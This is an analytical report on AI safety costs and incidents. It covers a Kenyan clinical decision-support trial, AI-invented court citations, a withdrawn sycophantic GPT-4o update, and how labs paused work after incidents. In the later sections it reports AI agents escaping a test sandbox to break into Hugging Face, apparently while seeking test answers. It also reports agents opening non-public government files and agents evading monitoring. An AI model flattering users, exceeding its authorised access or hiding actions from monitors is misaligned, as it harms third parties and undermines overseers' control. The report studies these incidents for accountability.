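Trained clinicians know which symptoms to record, so a model that works with them should have better information. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult for its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. GPT-4o reads the patient's record in the background each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the decision.

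*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the tool's introduction from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and those without it handled 18,990. (These add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849.) Then 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 randomly chosen visit records.

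| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The error rates in the table are estimates calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The tool appears to have been useful, but the raters judged that about half the visits still contained a treatment error.

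The raters often disagreed. Two doctors judging whether the same record contained a treatment error scored 0.22 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better even if the treatment is the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but chance could explain the difference, and Penda had no answers from about 60% of patients. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the raters and employed several of the co-authors.

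### When fewer warnings protect patients better

Early versions of AI Consult gave too many red warnings about gaps in a patient's history. The warnings were reasonable, but to act on all of them, clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too drastically. Penda found that clinicians start to ignore alerts when there are too many, so it made the tool more lenient about history but kept red warnings for missing vital signs such as temperature. Penda made this choice during testing, without a controlled comparison, but the reasoning is sound.

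Penda preferred GPT-4o to reasoning models because it was quicker, although reasoning models can give better answers to hard medical questions. Clinicians found it awkward to change a treatment plan once the patient had heard it, so a less capable model could prevent more errors than a stronger one that answered too late. When heavy use slowed the tool down, engineers rewrote the software so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average.

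Even with these changes, clinicians using the tool left red warnings unresolved in the first month almost as often as the other group, for whom the software calculated warnings but did not show them. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed experienced users to help their colleagues, and told each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

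The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The engineers also made the tool faster during the first month, so the coaching may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a clinic that bought only the software might get a much smaller benefit.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the tool group and barely changed in the other group. This suggests that people don't always become careless when a model checks their work.

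### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed almost immediately. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

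Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 1,088 patients in the tool group and only 401 in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, but it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

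Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI support tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* opened with this result and mentioned patient outcomes in the next line. But the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

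The trial may have been too small for the benefit of better decisions to show up in its main result. Korom and colleagues' raters found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of cases, so most of those errors did no visible harm within two weeks. If failures fell by 12.7%, as treatment errors did, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting such a small change would require about 45,000 patients in each group, nearly ten times as many as this trial had.

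Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The diagnosis may matter for the rest of the child's life, but it would not necessarily have changed the 14-day result. This is one clinician's account, so it is not evidence of how often such cases occur.

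Clinicians' responses to the warnings probably also limited the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. More pressure to follow the advice might help patients, but forcing clinicians to follow every warning would introduce new errors, because the experts judged 42 of the warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

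The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm. Independent reviewers did not link any of the 27 hospital admissions or 6 deaths across both groups to the tool. The trial had too few of these events to detect a small increase in rare harms.

### The price of the extra check

Running the model for AI Consult cost an average of $0.04 per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and any extra time with the tool was probably less than a minute. The nurses' review in the earlier hospital example cost $0.60 per message. Penda's arrangement is cheaper because the model checks the work of a clinician whose time is already part of the visit.

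Agweyu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the tool might prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, although the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. If the true figure is five, the model's cost of $40 per 1,000 patients comes to $8 for each failure prevented. If every visit also took a full minute longer, clinicians would spend about 17 extra hours, or a little over three hours for each failure prevented.

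These figures leave out the engineers and the coaching, as well as the electronic records, which Penda had used since 2017. They also leave out possible savings. ReachMD, a site for health professionals, reports that antibiotic-related costs were lower with the tool, but gives no amount.

The trial's results appeared about a year after it ended, and OpenAI had released several stronger models by then. Penda could easily replace GPT-4o because it designed the tool to work with any model. But if clinicians fully follow only a fifth of the red warnings, a better model may change less than better timing or more coaching would.

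### Other countries and languages

The same model may protect people less well in a country that its training data barely covers. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most of this data comes from high-income health systems, so a model's advice may not suit local diseases or the tests a clinic can perform. Penda supplied AI Consult with summaries of clinical guidelines and stopped it from asking for tests unavailable in its clinics. A smaller clinic that used GPT-4o without such changes could receive more irrelevant warnings, and its staff might learn to ignore them.

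The gap may be wider in languages other than English. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in five other languages than in English. These tests and trials cannot show whether protection from harm is also worse in other languages. TRIDENT's requests were in English, apart from translations for DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese model, and Bean and colleagues recruited only English speakers. Good results in English are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would recognise an emergency described in Swahili.

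Testing this need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Repeating the trial in another language would also require doctors to adapt the scenarios and researchers to run it, but a company that already sells a medical chatbot in that language could probably afford it.

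## The record of deployed systems: incidents, pauses and lost contracts

Agweyu and colleagues could estimate how often treatment failed at Penda's clinics because they followed the patients who recovered as well as those who didn't. Outside a trial, failures become known through court rulings, lawsuits, news reports and company disclosures. These records are less complete, but they include losses that tests would miss, such as a client losing a lawsuit because of invented precedents.

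### Invented court citations

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and handed in supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

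*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes this case and many later ones. Charlotin generally adds a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material a model invented. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog. It had 1,455 in mid-May, so it grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

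When a lawyer files an AI-assisted brief with false citations, the opposing party and the court lose time and money, as a New York judge warned in a ruling described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer's own client can lose much more. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a defence lawyer cited 60 decisions, 14 of which did not exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one in response to the court's order to explain the first filing. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay about $38,900 in fees and costs.

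Human review did not prevent an expensive error in Illinois, described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. A partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to draft part of a filing, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cited cases. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. Each lawyer seems to have left the checking to someone else, whereas the nurses in the earlier hospital example knew that catching errors was their job.

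Most penalties are much smaller. Legal Reader reports fines totaling more than $1.15 million, or about $1,000 each if spread evenly over the 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some courts only issue a warning, while others suspend the lawyer. A Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course for filing a brief with seven false or misrepresented quotations, but still granted part of his motion. The lawyer had asked Claude to fix invented quotations that a clerk found in an earlier draft, and he did not review the result.

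Judges hold the person who files a document responsible for it, and few would dispute that lawyers should read the precedents they cite. It is harder to decide what to expect of people without lawyers, who account for 60% of the US cases. They may not know that a model can invent a precedent, and they can't easily pay someone to check.

Developers could help by having software look up each citation before the user sees it. This should reduce capability little, since it need not make a model refuse more or reason less well. Charlotin has built a checker of this kind. But only 53% of the 3,609 errors that Legal Reader described were citations to cases that do not exist. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, which a simple lookup would miss. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article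 that found rates of 17–33% in such tools.

### Flattery, and deaths after conversations with a chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in routine tests, and users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

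Returning to the previous version cost little, and testing for sycophancy earlier would have cost even less. But the update did well on a common measure of helpfulness, whether users liked the answers. A developer who relied on that measure would have counted the withdrawal as a loss of capability, even though flattery can leave users worse off.

Families and governments have accused ChatGPT of causing much more serious harm. A lawsuit covered in Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had ignored safety warnings and put children at risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more states, led by officials from both parties, sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached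 users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* also mentions more than 30 lawsuits over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

It is uncertain what part the chatbot played in these deaths. A transcript can show what the model wrote but not what the person would have done without it, and people in crisis may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. It is also hard to choose the right safeguard. A model that ended every conversation about suicide would never coach anyone, but it could leave a frightened person alone, much as the refusals in *IatroBench* left a patient without a plan for stopping alprazolam.

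### Agents that went where they should not

An agent can cause harm even when no one asks it to do anything dangerous. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has since cited a hack of an Australian government website containing health information. He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

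It is unclear whether the agent exposed any patient's records. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) cites a lawyer, Katie Nadro, who said around the start of October that no reported case of a rogue agent had led to a confirmed breach of other people's regulated data. This is somewhat reassuring, but a breach can go unconfirmed for a long time, and patients would struggle to discover one themselves.

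A larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Outside researchers put the number of agents at about 700, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

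Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared related to such tests. OpenAI's investigation probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, according to experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate excludes staff time and Hugging Face's own costs.

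The main OpenAI model in the incident was a research model with reduced safeguards. One reason to test models this way is that active safeguards can hide how dangerous a model could be. But the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented, and in this incident it failed to do so.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state attorney general's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented and a "warning shot". It also told NPR that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

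Both sides have a point. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems broke into places they should not have. But OpenAI conceded after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This supports California's claim that the company could have done more, though it does not necessarily show that the company could have predicted this attack.

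A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued earlier over the same intrusion. Specialists called its lawsuit the first public attempt to hold a developer responsible for an incident that AI systems caused on their own. The harm the group alleges is indirect. It says it had to divert staff and money to explaining the attack to regulators and the public. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, and Hugging Face has not joined it.

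California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate for computing power alone. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state's request for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties.

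### What an incident count leaves out

None of these records includes the uses that went well, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. If people had filed a million court documents with a model's help, the 2,184 cases on Charlotin's list would be about 0.2% of them. If they had filed 20,000, the share would be about 11%. The list also leaves out invented citations that no judge noticed.

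The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents by the time California sued, but the state says the company admitted to more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. Florida refers to tens of thousands of instances under investigation at OpenAI and its competitors, including agents that bypassed guardrails or tried to avoid monitoring. The three figures describe different kinds of events, and two of them come from governments that are suing the company.

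Companies also disclose incidents unevenly. According to CNA, developers have often reported breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them. OpenAI promised in September to disclose incidents even when their significance is uncertain. If it does so and its competitors do not, its agents could appear to be the least safe.

Better monitoring can also make a developer's record look worse. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year, and one detects 80 of them while the other detects 20. A customer who compared their reports would choose the developer that knew less about its own systems. Even a developer that monitors carefully may undercount its incidents. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

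Finally, a safeguard that works may leave nothing to record. If a pause in training prevented another intrusion, that intrusion will not appear on any list of incidents. The harm from delay is just as hard to see, because a security team that would have found a flaw with a better model will not know that it missed one.

### What developers gave up

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work after the intrusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pauses and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted.

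| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Running its leading models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet, from July | Piece by piece, under stricter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, announced on 18 August | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from September | 1 October, after 11 days |

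These were partial pauses. OpenAI said the August pause "did not halt all research", and work on customer products continued. The two pauses in training on its latest models totaled 25 days, or about 7% of a year. By comparison, Gan's calculations included pauses of up to 12 months.

The September pause came after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. It also came soon after reports of agents exceeding their tasks on US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

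OpenAI announced on 23 October that it was restarting training, and its models now train without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The exercise also exposed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use, and Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version. The pause therefore also benefited people who have never used OpenAI's products. But METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses they found in its safeguards.

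Some of the costs will continue. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run those models. Anthropic's weapons filter adds about 1%, but it checks only for a narrow set of requests and answers, while OpenAI's system has to follow an agent's actions and reasoning through a whole task.

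The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. California alleges that this process was too slow on 20 September. It says that OpenAI detected an escaping agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for two hours until people intervened. Stopping runs automatically would be quicker, but every false alarm would interrupt expensive work.

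In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The lost sales and the damage the model might have done are both unknown.

Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic described halting external cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers, who could otherwise have been improving its products.

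OpenAI and Anthropic took more care for a while despite having close rivals, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' race model would predict. This may be because lawsuits, regulators and customers give a company reasons to be careful after a public failure. It is harder to tell whether a company would pause for as long before anything had gone wrong.

### A pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

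Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped this pledge, under which the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

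This is close to what the race model predicts, but there is also a safety argument for the new policy. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, a less careful company may build the next powerful model first. The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it, and the condition would rarely be met in a close race.

Even with this policy, Anthropic paused some of its training six months later. But pausing selected environments for several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development until the safeguards are ready, which the old pledge could have required. Hospitals and other customers also lost a commitment they could have relied on. A company that has promised to stop must explain itself if it carries on, but without that promise it can decide case by case, weighing safety against its market position.

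### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public loss of business came from a customer that objected to its limits on use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The department then wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

The talks broke down in February 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision on 3 March. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that military contractors now have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use Claude. The $200 million excludes the contractors' business, so it is only a rough guide to what Anthropic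 stands to lose.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, since the government had relied on two different laws. In California, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning:

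- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks that it does not want the model to perform.
- The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use such restrictions to block national security work that the contract allowed.
- The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the law is concerned with what a supplier does and not with its motives.

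The second point has some merit, because a buyer needs to know what a model will do, and a restriction that appears during a military operation could endanger people. The hidden limit in Fable 5 later gave customers some reason to worry about this, although it had nothing to do with defence. But in the Pentagon dispute, the department knew about the two exceptions and could have bought a different model without calling the company a security risk.

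Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards. They also warn that developers will avoid adding safeguards if the department can blacklist them over any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

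The case was still open in November. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed a rehearing because, in its view, the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

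Anthropic treated its restrictions on the two uses like the limit on severe errors in the hospital example, as something no amount of revenue could outweigh. The model was worth less to the Pentagon because it would refuse work the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. Better training could not have satisfied both, because they disagreed about what the model should do.

### Whether to slow down

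Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

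The three men run competing companies, so their agreement is significant, but it is easy to agree in general terms. An outside evaluator slows a developer only a little. The harder promise, to slow down when others do, depends on a coordination scheme that nobody had yet agreed on. A slowdown could also help the companies that are ahead when it begins, so their rivals have reason to be suspicious.

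Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, each company can judge when its own model is ready, without waiting for less careful rivals to agree. OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that companies can do this, but Anthropic's change of policy suggests that they may not keep doing it when a rival is close.

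President Trump has rejected a slowdown and promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Delay has drawbacks, including for the patients discussed earlier, who would otherwise get no help. A slowdown that applied only to American companies could also let foreign developers catch up, unless Amodei's third step succeeded. Neither point establishes what pace would be too fast, and the administration has asked companies only for a voluntary safety accord.

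State governments have gone further, including some that benefit financially from the AI boom. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. California still sued OpenAI. Florida's request is the closest to Amodei's first step, in which companies voluntarily let outsiders examine their work, but Florida wants a court to forbid OpenAI from developing any new model until a third party has approved its safeguards.

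## Figures on safety budgets and the cost of legal compliance

Companies and governments lack good figures for how much developers spend on safety, even as they argue about how fast AI should advance. Developers rarely publish their spending, so researchers have mostly counted papers instead. There are more estimates of the cost of obeying the law, but the most widely cited ones date from 2021, years before anyone had to comply.

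### Safety's share of AI papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimates that about 2% of AI publications concern safety, in the middle of the 1–3% range that Bengio and colleagues cited. The figure first appeared in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, adds papers up to the end of 2023. It counts about 45,000 safety articles since 2018, still about 2% of the total, which implies more than two million AI articles.

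To get these numbers, ETO's researchers wrote a definition of AI safety, trained a machine-learning model to recognise articles that fit it, and ran the model on a huge collection of academic work. The definition is very broad, and the model sometimes includes articles that don't fit it. But the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish.

The number of AI safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, growing by 312%. If AI research as a whole had only doubled, safety's share of it would have doubled too, and a single figure of 2% for the whole period would not show that rise. Safety research has also grown quickly at the main machine-learning conferences since 2023, so 2% is probably too low for 2026.

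Estimates of safety's share of AI research depend even more on the definition of safety than on the date. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from leading companies and universities, or 12.5%. That is about six times ETO's share, partly because reliability covers a lot of work that a narrower count would leave out.

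The same study found that companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, and that research on deployment in fields such as healthcare and finance has large gaps. The growth in safety papers may therefore help a hospital less than the totals suggest. To fill the gaps, outside researchers would need data from systems in use, and the study argues that they would probably also need protection from liability.

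Paper counts are a particularly poor guide to individual companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model classified each one by its title. The share of safety research was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But Anthropic's share may have fallen because its product teams began to publish more. The analysis also gives a blog post about a new feature the same weight as a year-long research project.

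### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI made the best-known public commitment on safety spending in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led a new team for this work, though the company expected many other teams to contribute.

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to six people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

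Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began but agreed that the company had not kept its promise. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of a later magazine investigation, puts the actual allocation at 1–2%, often on the oldest hardware. That figure is second-hand but consistent with what Leike said.

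The promise would have been hard to check even if OpenAI had tried to keep it. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Suppose that was 100 units, and OpenAI then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. Giving safety 20 units in total would keep the promise on one reading, but would be only 1.3% of the 1,500 units used over the four years. Giving it 20 units every year would be 5.3%.

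### Newer figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported instead that Anthropic devotes 6–12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, which seems to combine the two figures.

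If the 6% estimate is right, safety's share would have to be more than five times larger to reach the proposed one-third. The estimate is also lower than the starting share in Gan's model, where safety gets 5% of all computing power and capability research gets 50%, which gives safety about 9% of the research total. But the 6% is the company's own estimate, covers only one week, and counts only computing power, which is one part of a budget. A team that interviews doctors about dangerous answers, for example, may spend much more on salaries than on chips.

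In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures would change if developers agreed to slow down together. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, which would make the next estimate more credible.

Some campaigners want a much larger shift than Bengio and colleagues do. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect. If both shares are of the total, at most 5% would remain for making models stronger, so safety would get at least five times as much computing power as capability.

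Staff figures are scarcer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of the first group came from teams that train or run models, so the move took effort away from capability. But outsiders can't convert these figures into a share of staff without knowing how many people already worked on each side.

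OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running its more capable models. This figure is easy to confuse with its 2023 promise. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing power it monitors. If the monitored work took a tenth of that power, monitoring would add only 2% to the total.

### One project, several budgets

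A company can relabel its work to meet a spending target without being dishonest, because many projects fit several labels. For example, training a model to stop inventing court cases could count as safety because it prevents harm to clients, as product quality because it fixes a fault that customers complain about, or as capability because it raises the model's score on factual tests.

The effect can be large. Imagine a company that spends $100 million on research:

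- $10 million on preventing help with weapons
- $20 million on reducing false medical and legal answers
- $15 million on protecting its systems from hackers
- $55 million on building stronger models

Safety gets 10% of the budget if the company counts only work on weapons, 30% if it also counts work on false answers, and 45% if it counts security as well. Under the broadest definition, the company has already passed the one-third target.

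Amodei says that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That work makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, but any large software company also has to fix security problems to protect its business. A useful disclosure would list the projects and their costs, so that readers could apply their own definition of safety spending.

### What AI researchers want

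Four surveys, three of them by the research project AI Impacts, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences whether safety research should get more priority than it does now. Asking about priorities avoids the problem of accounting for safety spending.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
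| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the 2023 survey in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five options from "much less" to "much more". The 70% is the share of respondents who chose "more" or "much more". They defined safety research as work mainly intended to reduce risks rather than improve capability. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) ran the 2019 survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

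The low response rates may have skewed the results. In 2023, 85% of researchers didn't answer. If only 40% of them wanted safety to have more priority, the true figure would be about 45%. The rise after 2016 is also hard to interpret because the surveys drew on different conferences. Still, support has been steady across three separate samples, so a clear majority is plausible.

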